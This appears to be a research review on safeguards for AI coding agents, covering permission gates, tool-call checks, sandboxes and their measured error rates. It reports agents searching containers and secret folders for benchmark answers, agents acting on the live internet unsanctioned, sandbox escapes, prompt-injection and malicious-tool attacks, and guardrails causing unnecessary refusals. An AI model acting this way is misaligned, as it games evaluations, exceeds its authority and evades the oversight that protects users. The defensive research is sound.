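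Safeguards for validity and safety also differ in when they have to act. Where *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* can't disable git's history commands in advance, it searches the transcript afterwards and marks an otherwise successful run as failed if the agent used them. This is enough to keep the score valid, but it comes too late to prevent harm.

Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on its tests of cyber skills in July 2026. In 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 cases in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. These actions failed, and AISI knows of no harm from them. The models were running without their safety filters and were being tested on hacking, so agents repairing code may be less likely to do this.

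Gui studied agents on ordinary programming tasks, using 20 hard bugs in Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. The container had no network access and no later git history, and the agents couldn't change any files. Nearly every model still looked for the answer. The searches started in the git history and spread to the rest of the container, including a folder meant for secrets. The agents found nothing, but on a developer's machine the same searches could have reached other projects and credentials.

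Gui's definition of cheating may be too broad. It puts queries about installed packages in the most serious group, although one of the 20 tasks concerns a package's dependencies and another concerns a library that fails to link. For safety, an agent's reason for searching matters less than what it can access, because a search for a missing library can expose an access token as easily as a search for the answer.

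### What a benchmark has to disclose

Le, Shi and Xing surveyed 13 benchmarks, datasets and repair tools for the problems they had found in their own tests. Five of the 13 work with language-model agents, five were designed for older repair tools, and three are collections of vulnerability records with no way to run the software.

None of the five benchmarks used with agents addresses all nine factors on the researchers' list. None of the 13 benchmarks in the survey closes the network at the container level, although PatchAgent and Agentless limit their agents to workflows without web access. Six of the 13, including SEC-bench, keep the full git history, and SEC-bench's containers also allow outgoing connections by default. A SEC-bench score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator says how they blocked access to both the git history and the network. The survey doesn't cover newer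 benchmarks such as CWE-bench, which does close the network.

The researchers propose that every report of a score should include:

- the exact prompt, with any instructions specific to a task
- the tools the agent had, and what it could reach on the network
- where the source code came from, and what the evaluator removed from it
- the checks a patch had to pass, such as the PoC, regression tests or developer's tests
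- an analysis of the failures that separates bad patches from timeouts and faults in the harness

They also recommend reporting scores with and without aids such as a proof of concept or build scripts, to show how much each one contributed.

CAISI's experience shows why the benchmark's documentation should specify these conditions. While reviewing its results on SWE-bench Verified, CAISI learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that their agents didn't have internet access, while its own did. It relied on the transcripts because it had found no clear statement of the preferred setup in the documentation.

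The checklist should also ask for the time and cost limits, the number of attempts, and the versions of the model and harness. With a longer time limit, the stalled safety check might have caused delays but few failures. Readers will put less weight on a 20-point difference if they know that each condition ran once, on 25 C and C++ bugs.

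## Checks on an agent's tool calls before they run

An agent changes a machine through tool calls, which are structured requests to write a file, run a command or contact a service. The harness carries out these requests, so it can allow, change or refuse each one before anything happens. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out that a reviewer who reads the agent's answer after the tools have returned can suppress an unsafe answer, but can't undo a change to a database or remove data from the model's context.

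Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares the same security-repair tasks with and without checks on the agent's tool calls before they execute. Trials on other kinds of work measure how many harmful actions a check stops and how much less legitimate work the agent completes, but not how the check affects patches.

### One file write through Metis

*Metis* describes an agent runtime built by Jun Yu, an independent researcher. Suppose an agent repairing the file server proposes to overwrite `handlers/preview.py` with a version that checks the resolved path. Metis handles the call in four steps:

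1. **Typing the call.** AI companies' models send their output in different formats, sometimes in fragments. Metis assembles the fragments into a call with an identifier, the name of a tool and an input, which here is the file's path and new contents.
2. **Checking permission.** Metis works through a fixed list and takes its decision from the first item that applies. It starts with plan mode, in which the agent may not change anything, so an old rule can't authorise a write there. Next come protected paths and secrets, then the configured rules, then whether the path is outside the permitted folder, and finally the default for the session's mode. The decision is to allow the call, ask the user or deny it.
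3. **Admitting or refusing the call.** If the model proposed several calls at once, Metis settles every open question before it starts any of them. It then runs the approved calls, one at a time where they might interfere with each other.
4. **Returning a result.** The model gets a result with the original identifier whether the write succeeded, failed or was refused. A refusal arrives as an error message, so the model knows that the file hasn't changed.

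Metis decides on each call using the tool, its input, the rules and the session's mode. It would therefore treat a correct repair of the preview handler the same as a version that disables previews, because both write to the same permitted file. Metis also can't undo a call. In one of Yu's ten fault tests, a write that failed partway left partial changes behind.

The evidence that the permission step works is narrow. Yu wrote one authorised and one unauthorised action for each of five routes to a tool, such as the built-in write tool and the shell. Metis made the right decision on all ten, but none of the actions ran. In bypass mode, Metis keeps its fixed checks but allows a call if its optional classifier fails, much as Claude Code did when its safety check stalled.

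### What a refusal tells the model

An agent that gets only "denied" has to guess what was wrong. For the file server, a more useful message would say that the path is outside the project and that test files belong in `tests/`.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) measured how a guard that checks tool calls affects task completion on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The guard's policy was written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard, 70.9% when it explained its refusals and 68.9% when it denied calls without explanation. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant. The effect of the guard with explanations varied by model, from a gain of 4.4 points to a loss of 6.5, so explaining refusals doesn't always prevent a drop in task completion.

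Agents running without the guard carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbade. The guard stopped 1,702 calls, and none of them took effect. This confirms that the enforcement works, but not that the policy forbade the right things.

### Four ways to make the decision

The permission step can rely on several kinds of check. Suppose the agent wants to delete `tests/old_exploit.py`:

| Check | How it would decide |
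|---|---|
| Rule-based permissions | Refuse if a rule protects the `tests` folder |
| Human approval | Show the user the proposed deletion and wait |
| Learned guardrail | Have a model judge the deletion, or apply a rule derived from past failures |
| Stated purpose | Compare the agent's claim about the deletion with the server's record of what the user authorised |

Rules take little compute and are predictable, but someone has to write them in advance. The project the agent is working on must also be unable to override them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), settings stored in a repository can't switch Claude Code into auto mode, where a model makes most permission decisions, or into the mode that bypasses permission checks. This matters for repair work because the agent may be working on code that nobody has vetted.

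Rules can change a tool call or its result as well as refuse the call. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* tested this on requests for stored records, adding one layer of rules at a time while keeping the agent and tasks the same. Once the rules limited which records a call could reach, removing protected fields prevented failures in another 9.9 percentage points of cases. Hiding whole fields and guarding writes prevented failures in a further 7.8 points, and masking credentials inside text in another 11.5. With the rules, agents fulfilled fewer requests overall but completed more that were both safe and useful, because many of their successes without the rules had been unsafe.

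Human approval can catch cases that no rule covers, but only if people read the prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic suggests that approval can become a habit, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how many harmful actions people let through.

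Anthropic reports that its auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure in the company's own tests. It also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but heavier users may have been more likely to adopt it.

### Error rates of Claude Code's permission gate

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode one action at a time. Yu cites their study to show that a task can succeed even when some of the agent's actions go beyond what the user authorised.

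At the time of the study, auto mode always allowed reads and searches. It also allowed file edits inside the project, because a developer can review them in version control. Other calls, including shell commands, went to a classifier. A fast filter checked each call first, and a slower reasoning step examined those it flagged. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output. It also didn't receive the agent's reasoning, so that the agent's arguments couldn't influence its decision.

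The researchers wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of operations work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how specific they were, how many targets they seemed to match and how much was at stake. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people had similar jobs. A fixed policy determined which targets each prompt authorised.

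Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something in these simulated systems:

| Actions | Unsafe actions that the gate allowed | Safe actions that the gate blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that it didn't judge | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

Anthropic had reported much lower error rates from real use, with 17% of overeager actions allowed and 0.4% of safe actions blocked. The two sets of figures are compatible because Ji and colleagues deliberately put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. The classifier's limited input probably made these cases harder, since a job's owner may appear only in a tool's output.

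When the stakes were higher, the gate blocked 34.8% of safe actions, up from 9.2%, but still allowed 74.7% of unsafe ones, down from 88.1%.

The gate allowed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the prompt named a single target, compared with 77.6% for the broadest prompts. The paper says the confidence intervals for these rates don't overlap, but the intervals it prints do (83.3% to 100%, and 65.6% to 88.9%). The mix of tasks also differed between the two groups, so this is weak evidence that the gate is better at catching broad actions.

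The agent safely completed 42 of the 128 tasks in auto mode, only slightly more than the 38 it completed with permission checks bypassed. The number of service-restart tasks completed safely rose from 14 to 19, while file-deletion tasks fell by one. Each prompt was run only once, so the overall difference could easily be due to chance.

Claude Opus judged whether each action was safe, and a person agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions. The study covers one model and the April 2026 version of auto mode, which Anthropic may have changed since. Its 81% figure measures how the gate handles ambiguous authority, not the share of unsafe actions the gate would miss during a vulnerability repair.

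### Running a command before approving it

A command's text may not reveal what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a command for deleting old build files and recompiling a project. The project's Makefile defines what `clean` deletes, which might be only the `build` folder or might include the source code and git history. An agent repairing a C program may run such commands many times.

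Their system, Caper, gives the command a trial run:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's container.
2. It runs the command with the network disabled and records the program's system calls. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
3. It condenses the recording into a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay and the agent gets the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

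Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems and with a baseline that had no approval step. CARE applies rules and refers unclear cases to a model. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models that judge the text of a request or call. YoloFS shows the agent its changes after each command and lets it undo them. The sixth is Claude Code's auto mode.

Wu and colleagues used two sets of tasks. The first was the 682 tasks in *SABER* (2026) that need only a shell. *SABER* places an agent in a project where the obvious way of carrying out a request causes harm, such as leaking a credential or deleting data. The second was YoloFS-Ext, which they built. In each of its 102 tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also has a harmless version, with the same request and command but a safe version of the tool.

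GLM-5.3-Flash was the agent in every row of the table:

| System | SABER: harm done | SABER: completed safely | Hidden harm: harm done | Hidden harm: completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | n/a |
| CARE | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 44.7% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
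| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 52.1% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | n/a |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper in Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode and Caper in Claude Code give the cleanest comparison because they share a harness, an agent and the model that makes the decisions. On SABER, the harm rate was 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper. The difference was much larger on the hidden-harm tasks, where the rate was 62.7% with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper.

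Caper also lowered the share of SABER tasks completed safely, from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%. Wu and colleagues emphasise that safe outcomes stayed about level, but they count a refusal before any harm as a safe outcome, and refusals rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. Some of these refusals were probably right, since some SABER requests are dangerous as written. Others may have blocked work that the agent could have done safely.

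Further tests on the hidden-harm tasks show why the trial run helps. Without the report, Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Asking the model to predict the command's effects reduced harm to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Reporting the observed effects reduced that to 1.0%. With the report, harm was 1.0% when the approver saw only the command and 7.8% when it also saw the full dialogue.

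The report's usefulness depends on a capable approver. When a weaker model was the approver, the report cut the share of twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

The median approval took 3.2 seconds. Model costs were $0.019 per task, compared with $0.017 for the same approver without the report. The sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one.

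These results are the best available evidence that a check can prevent harm without blocking much safe work, but they probably favour Caper somewhat. Wu and colleagues designed the hidden-harm tasks around file changes, which Caper is good at observing. They also ran each task once per system. A rollback restores only the container, so Caper has to keep the command from changing anything outside the container during the trial.

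### Guardrails learned from past failures

The guardrail models in that comparison judge individual calls. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) instead derives written rules from earlier failures and gives them to the agent as instructions. It doesn't intercept calls, so the agent can ignore the rules.

Each rule specifies when it applies, what to avoid, any exceptions and what to do instead. Under one rule, an agent fixing a bug exposed by a failing test shouldn't change the test to make it pass unless the task asks for that. It should instead fix the program and rerun the test.

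Dai and Wang derived 15 guardrails from 461 recorded failures, then tested them on 100 other tasks. Every task contained one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each task three times with the guardrails and three times without:

| Outcome | Without AgentGuard | With AgentGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal behaviour, such as exceeding the task or inventing a result | 69.0% | 26.7% |
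| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned unnecessarily | 0% | 19.3% |
| Complete success | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Three reviewers then judged how the guardrails affected each of the 300 guarded runs. They rated the effect beneficial in 129, neutral in 139 and adverse in 32. Utility loss occurred in 55 runs, including 29 of the beneficial ones, where the guardrails prevented a harmful action but the agent also dropped legitimate work. The average number of tool calls per run rose by 4.1%, from 21.8 to 22.7, and the cost rose by 2.5%.

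The reduction in abnormal behaviour is too large to be due to chance. However, the reviewers could tell which runs had guardrails, and all the runs used the same repository, the Python library Click. Every task also contained a trap, so the guardrails would have fewer chances to help in ordinary work, where they could still cause unnecessary refusals.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that written guidelines alone were ineffective because they required precise edits from agents that had only coarse editing tools. Its solution combines guidelines with narrower tools, including one that can change only the body of a named function. AgentGuard may have done better because it loads only the rules relevant to the current instruction and suggests an alternative action, but the two studies also used different tasks.

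Changing an agent's tools can prevent some unsafe calls before a check has to catch them. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compared 8,868 pairs of runs, with one run in each pair using a basic tool interface and the other a modified one. In 154 pairs, only the basic run contained an unsafe request, and in 17, only the modified run did. These counts include requests that the system refused, so they measure what agents attempted, not the resulting harm.

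### Checking the agent's stated purpose

An agent's explanation for a call can sound reasonable and still be wrong. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore requires the agent to state its purpose in fixed fields that a server can check. The fields include the operation, the target, the expected effect, the risk level and any untrusted material that influenced the call. The server compares them with the actual call and with its own records of the user's request and the current policy.

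Suppose the agent repairing the file server wants old bug reports about path traversal, and the user has authorised it to read up to 50. For a numerical limit like this, the server requires:

$$\text{amount in the call} \le \text{amount claimed} \le \text{amount authorised}$$

If an agent requests 20 reports and claims to be requesting 20, the call passes this check. If it requests 500 but claims 20, the call fails because the claim is false. If it requests 500 and claims 500, the claim is true, but the call still fails because it exceeds the agent's authority.

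The server allows the call, sends it to a person for review, or denies it. It denies the call if there is a clear contradiction and sends it for review if there is uncertainty or missing evidence. A good explanation cannot give the agent more authority than it already had.

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, and the system gave the specified result in all of them. It admitted none of the 96 scenarios designed to contain a serious contradiction. This shows that the software follows its specification, but it doesn't show whether real agents make claims the software can use. In an exploratory test where hosted models wrote the claims, the current version of the checks gave the expected result in only 152 of 224 attempts (68%).

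It is also unclear how much checking the claims adds to existing controls. In a test based on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, existing controls already kept all 12 attack proposals from running automatically. With the claims checked, the proposals were denied outright.

The approach suits actions with clear limits, such as exporting records. It may be harder to use for code repair, because the user often can't say in advance which files a fix will change. A narrow authorisation could block the correct repair, and a broad one would leave little for the server to check.

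### Using the history of a session

Some calls are harmful only because of what came before. An agent might read an access token to run a test and later paste the test's output, including the token, into a public bug report. A check of the bug report alone may not detect the problem.

*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each new action using relevant history stored outside the agents. It converts actions from different agents and tools into one format, then applies explicit rules and looks for sensitive values recorded earlier in the session. If these checks are inconclusive, a model assesses the action, and a final stage handles any cases still unresolved. Administrators can add rules without changing the agents.

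On 1,220 cases from a public benchmark, OpenAgentFlow caught 96.59% of unsafe actions and wrongly intervened in 1.96% of safe ones. It was 94.00% accurate on 300 cases that the researchers wrote. The system can check only actions that pass through it and track only values that its monitoring points record.

OpenAgentFlow missed 3.4% of unsafe actions on the public benchmark, while Claude Code's gate missed 81.0% in Ji and colleagues' study. These rates don't show which gate is better because the tests covered different kinds of tasks. The public benchmark is based on AgentDojo, where the unsafe actions come from attacks, whereas Ji and colleagues tested ordinary requests with unclear limits. A gate's error rate is informative only for tasks similar to those it was tested on.

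### Security repairs with and without a check

*SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions. In one example, an agent proposed a fix for SQL injection that would have broken the application and left the vulnerability open. The guardrail gave the change a risk score of 0.8, above its limit of 0.7, and blocked it. It then allowed a corrected version that passed values to the database separately from the command. This single example shows that a check could in principle reject a bad patch, but not how often it would do so or how many good patches it would block.

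*Metis* reports one pair of runs on the same repair task, labelled "baseline" and "mediated". In the mediated run, Metis ran a fixed set of regression tests after each change to the files and added the results to the model's context. It didn't do this in the baseline run, so the labels refer to this testing and not to permission checks. The task was to contain a panic, a type of crash in the Go programming language, not to repair a security flaw.

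| | Baseline | With automatic test results |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden test for the bug | Failed | Passed |
| Regression tests for the affected package | Failed | Passed |
| Tests for the whole project | Failed | Failed |
| Time | 557 seconds | 303 seconds |
| Tool calls | 33 | 19 |

The baseline patch left a file that wouldn't compile. The other patch fixed the bug, but four tests unrelated to the task failed, apparently because of the configuration or the machine. Yu had decided in advance to count a run as a success only if all the project's tests passed, so both runs count as failures.

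This was one pair of runs with one model, and the baseline ran first. Yu makes no causal claim from it. The difference could come from the test results, ordinary variation between runs, or the order of the runs.

A proper trial of permission checks could run the same model and harness on the public CWE-bench tasks, with several attempts per task both with and without the check. It would need to record unsafe actions, cost and pass rate, and it should also count how often the check blocks legitimate security work. For example, an agent repairing a file server has good reason to test it by requesting `../../etc/passwd`, and a check that judges the command by its text could easily mistake that test for an attack.

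## Confinement by the operating system

A check on a tool call examines a command such as `pytest tests/`, but not what the test scripts then do. In the file server project, a test script could start another process that sends the developer's access token to an outside server, and the output would show only that every test passed.

To do any of this, a program must make system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Rules at this level can limit what a command does even when its text looks harmless, if they also cover every process the command starts. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a runtime that checks the agent's file tools and also runs its compilers, test runners and shell scripts in a sandbox, because those programs could otherwise bypass the file checks.

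### What each boundary confines

Most sandboxes combine several of these boundaries:

| Boundary | What it confines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File permissions and read-only folders | Which files a program can read or change | Everything in the folders the agent needs |
| Container | Which files, processes and networks a program can see | Whatever is in the container, and flaws in the kernel it shares with the host |
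| Virtual machine | The same, but with a separate kernel | Whatever is in the machine, and flaws in the software that runs it |
| Network rules | Which sites or addresses a program can contact | What it sends to the permitted ones |
| System-call filter | Which kinds of request a program can make to the kernel | Harmful uses of the permitted kinds |

*SideKernel* (2026) calls containers weaker than microVMs, because an attacker in a microVM has to escape the virtual machine before reaching the host. It doesn't settle how microVMs compare with Seatbelt, the macOS sandbox, which shares the host's kernel but has the kernel enforce its rules. That comparison depends on which attacks one wants to stop.

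Start-up time also matters if every command gets a fresh sandbox, since an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives rough start-up times of 100 milliseconds for a Firecracker microVM, 200 for gVisor and 300 for a Docker container without root access. Their own sandbox, which uses only the Linux kernel's built-in rules and a small supervising program, takes about 6 milliseconds. These differences hardly matter if one container serves the whole session.

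*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) distinguishes the mechanism that enforces a boundary from the policy that sets what the agent may reach. A stronger virtual machine doesn't keep the developer's access tokens from the agent if the policy allows them inside it. Even a strict policy fails if the agent breaks the mechanism, as agents did in an incident at OpenAI.

Not all coding agents include an operating-system sandbox. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, Codex and Gemini CLI had one in July 2026, and Claude Code offered one as an option. OpenCode, which ran most of the agents on CWE-bench, had only permission rules, so any stronger confinement had to come from the container around it.

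### What fixed rules cost

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much less work agents complete under fixed rules. They ran twelve coding agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of general command-line tasks, with three attempts per task at each of three levels of restriction. The agents learned of the rules only when an operation failed.

| Level | What the agent can do | Tasks completed |
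|---|---|---|
| Open | Act as root, change any file and contact any site | 72.5% |
| Ordinary user | The same, but without root access | 66.9% |
| Strict | Write only to certain folders and contact only listed sites, with further limits on privileges | 65.1% |

These rates cover the 82 tasks that the researchers confirmed were still possible under the strict rules, and exclude seven that had become impossible. Losing root access accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost, so the network and file rules had a smaller effect than one might expect. One reason is that the list of permitted sites has 205 entries, including common package sources, and agents could often find an equivalent of a blocked file on those sites.

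Most of the loss came from 32 tasks whose published solution no longer worked under the strict rules. On those tasks, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance. An evaluator can therefore estimate the loss beforehand by running the published solutions under the rules. For a repair benchmark, this would mean applying each reference patch, building the project and running its tests under the rules.

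The strict rules also raised every agent's average cost per task, by 16% to 167%. In two tasks examined more closely, agents almost always abandoned the blocked route and built a substitute, for instance by compiling tools from source.

Davidovich and colleagues measured the drawbacks of the rules but not how many attacks they stop. Even the strict rules restrict only changes to files, so an agent could still read a credential left on the machine.

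### AgentBouncer, step by step

Fixed rules have to exist before anyone knows what a task will need. *AgentBouncer*, by Pascal Joos and Michael Pradel, combines them with a language model that judges whatever the rules don't cover:

1. AgentBouncer starts with the user's task. Before each tool call runs, it also receives the call, the tool's description and the text in which the agent explained the call.
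2. The tool runs in a container. When it makes a system call involving files, processes or the network, a Linux feature called seccomp passes the call to AgentBouncer before the kernel executes it.
3. AgentBouncer reduces the call to an operation, a target and, for files, whether the program wants to read or write. An example is opening `/dev/null` for writing.
4. It looks for an answer it already has. This may be an earlier decision from the same run or one of the 60 entries in a preset profile, which allow routine operations such as running system programs.
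5. If there is no answer, the model judges whether the operation is necessary for the task and whether it is safe.
6. The kernel executes an allowed call. A refused one returns a permission error, and the program can carry on with the rest of its work. AgentBouncer adds a note about the model's refusals to the tool's output so that the agent knows what happened.

The model should refuse any unsafe action, however necessary it seems, and allow any action that is both safe and clearly necessary. In other cases, the less obvious the need for an action, the more certain its safety must be. For example, adding a line to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that run when a terminal opens, may be right if the user wants to change the terminal's settings, but it makes no sense when the task is to update a README.

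Network traffic needs separate treatment because a system call shows only a connection's address and port, and encryption usually hides the rest. Downloading a package and uploading a stolen key could look identical. AgentBouncer blocks direct connections to other machines and sends traffic through a proxy, which decrypts each web request and gives the model the full address and content before it decides.

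Unlike the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, AgentBouncer's model receives the agent's explanation, because it has to take into account why a program is running. It doesn't receive the output of earlier tool calls.

### Installing a package during a repair

Suppose the file server's tests need a missing library, and the agent runs `pip install` to get it. The package comes with an installation script that also tries to read the developer's private SSH key, which gives access to other machines. AgentBouncer would probably decide as follows:

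| Operation | What decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Start the system's copy of Python and load its libraries | Preset profile | Allow |
| Download the package from the registry | Model, through the proxy | Allow, because the tests need it |
| Write the first file to the project's package folder | Model | Allow, and extend the permission to the whole folder |
| Write the remaining files | The folder's permission | Allow |
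| Read the private SSH key | Model | Refuse |

The model's instructions are to refuse access to private keys unless the task explicitly requires it. If the installation script handles the error, the installation finishes and the agent can run the tests.

Cutting off network access instead would block the whole installation, and a container that included the developer's home folder would let the script read the key. *Code as Agent Harness* puts temporary dependency installation in a middle permission tier but network access in the highest, so an agent in the middle tier could install only packages that someone had already downloaded.

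AgentBouncer also keeps its decisions until the task ends, so permissions outlast the need for them. Wang and Zheng point out that an installation needs the network, while the tests that follow may not. Their sandbox lets the harness detect when the test program starts and withdraw network access for the rest of the run.

### Results against other defences

Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer on 340 attacks. They paired each of 85 harmful goals, such as deleting a system file or stealing credentials, with four ways of delivering it to the agent: an instruction inserted into the task, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the machine, and malicious code in the repository. In each attack, the agent was asked to fix an ordinary bug from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.6 Luna was both the agent's model and the judge.

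The comparison included several kinds of defence. AgentSpec applies handwritten rules to each tool call. The researchers tested Llama Guard, a safety classifier, on the initial prompt and on every tool call. Drift checks whether each call fits a plan. AgentSentinel monitors programs and kills a process after it has done something unsafe.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Bugs fixed when there was no attack | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the defence | Added model cost |
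|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | n/a | n/a |
| AgentSpec | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% | 12% |
| Llama Guard, initial prompt | 84.1% | 75.3% | n/a | 5% |
| Llama Guard, every call | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% | about 200% |
| Drift | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% | about 280% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% | 364% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% | 38% |

AgentBouncer stopped far more attacks than any other defence that left the agent able to work. Llama Guard stopped nearly as many when it checked every call, but it blocked so many harmless calls that the agent fixed only one of 85 bugs. The small differences in bugs fixed between AgentBouncer, AgentSentinel and no defence could be due to chance, since a single bug changes the fix rate by more than one percentage point.

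The attacks that used malicious tools give the clearest evidence for checking system calls. One tool validated a patch as advertised but also deleted a system file without disclosing it. Drift, which examines only the conversation and the tool calls, stopped none of these 85 attacks, while AgentBouncer stopped 93%. AgentSentinel could detect the deletions but reacted too late. Across all 340 attacks, 24 took full effect and another 37 took partial effect before it killed the process.

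Most of the 36 attacks that got past AgentBouncer consisted of operations that don't look harmful on their own.

When there was no attack, AgentBouncer raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and added $0.0036 in model costs. It made about 28,000 decisions per task, but only about eight needed the model. Joos and Pradel estimate that sending every decision to the model would take 25 hours and cost $13 per task.

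#### When a refusal looks like a repair

AgentBouncer wrongly refused at least one operation in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but most of those calls still worked. In the attack runs, 79% of the wrong refusals involved `/etc/passwd`. Commands such as `ls` open this file to look up user names, and they show numbers instead of names if they can't open it.

The same refusal could mislead an agent that is repairing a vulnerability, a case Joos and Pradel didn't test. An agent working on the file server would request `../../etc/passwd` to see whether the attack works. The model's instructions say to refuse access to this file unless the task explicitly requires it. If the model refused, the unpatched server would return an error and appear to be fixed. AgentBouncer's note about the refusal should help the agent notice the mistake. Testing with a harmless file just outside the shared folder would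 be safer.

### Fixed rules or a model as judge

Joos and Pradel also ran AgentBouncer without the model, so that it refused everything the preset profile didn't allow. No attack succeeded, but the agent fixed only 8.2% of the bugs. This result understates how many bugs an agent could fix under fixed rules, because the profile didn't let it edit the project, and any rules written for coding would. The loss of 7.4 points in the Terminal-Bench trial is a better guide to how much sensible fixed rules reduce performance, although the tasks were different.

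*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) provides evidence that mostly fixed rules can also stop attacks. In the paper's system, ZTAC, the agent can't open project files, run programs or use the network itself. It sends each request to a broker, a separate program that applies the rules and asks a person about sensitive cases. Of 74 attacks, 2 succeeded and 14 waited for a person's decision. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 legitimate operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows. It also depends on people reading the requests, and they can start approving them out of habit.

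Fixed rules are much faster than a model. ZTAC's broker adds about 4 milliseconds to a request, while AgentBouncer's model takes 3.3 seconds for each judgement. Fixed rules also give the same answer to the same request every time, whatever text is in the prompt. AgentBouncer's model reads the user's task, and the two kinds of attack that inserted text into the task succeeded 14.1% of the time, twice as often as the other two. Most of those successes weren't clearly harmful, so the inserted text's effect on the model's judgement may explain only part of the difference.

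Fixed rules are probably best wherever the answer doesn't depend on the task. Repairing the file server never requires the developer's private SSH key, so there is no reason to ask a model about it. A model is more useful for questions such as whether a particular download is needed. AgentBouncer settles 97% of its decisions from its preset profile, but by default that profile contains no refusals, because the researchers didn't want to tailor it to their attacks. Someone deploying AgentBouncer could add a few.

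### The gap between checking and using

In a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, a decision is right when a system makes it but wrong by the time the action happens. Suppose the patched file server resolves a path, confirms that the file is inside `/srv/share` and then opens it. If the path starts to refer to a different file between the check and the opening, the server opens that file instead.

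*Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the equivalent problem in agents, which read or validate something in one step and act on it in a later step, when it may have changed. The delay can be long because the model has to produce its next action first. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that an agent using a web browser cannot check a page and act on it in a single step.

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers on the boundary between agents and the machines they run on. He traces security problems at this boundary to systems that check authority once and then keep trusting it, and he finds the same fault in permissions that remain valid after the subtask that needed them ends. The fault also affected Claude Code, which in versions earlier than 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project.

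The survey found only two papers that study this problem directly in agents. In one of them, *Mind the Gap*, the combined defences reduced the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%.

AgentBouncer decides immediately before the kernel acts, which leaves little time for anything to change in between. But it also remembers decisions, and these can become outdated. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted designs that remember decisions for this reason. Joos and Pradel reply that if someone alters an approved script, the new version still has to make system calls to do harm, and AgentBouncer checks those too.

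Other systems tie the decision more closely to the action. ZTAC works out which file a request refers to, decides whether to allow access to it, and confirms that it has reached the same file before reading it. A person's approval covers one use of the exact request they saw. Wang and Zheng's supervisor copies the destination of a network connection, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself.

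### Isolation and access control on the same tests

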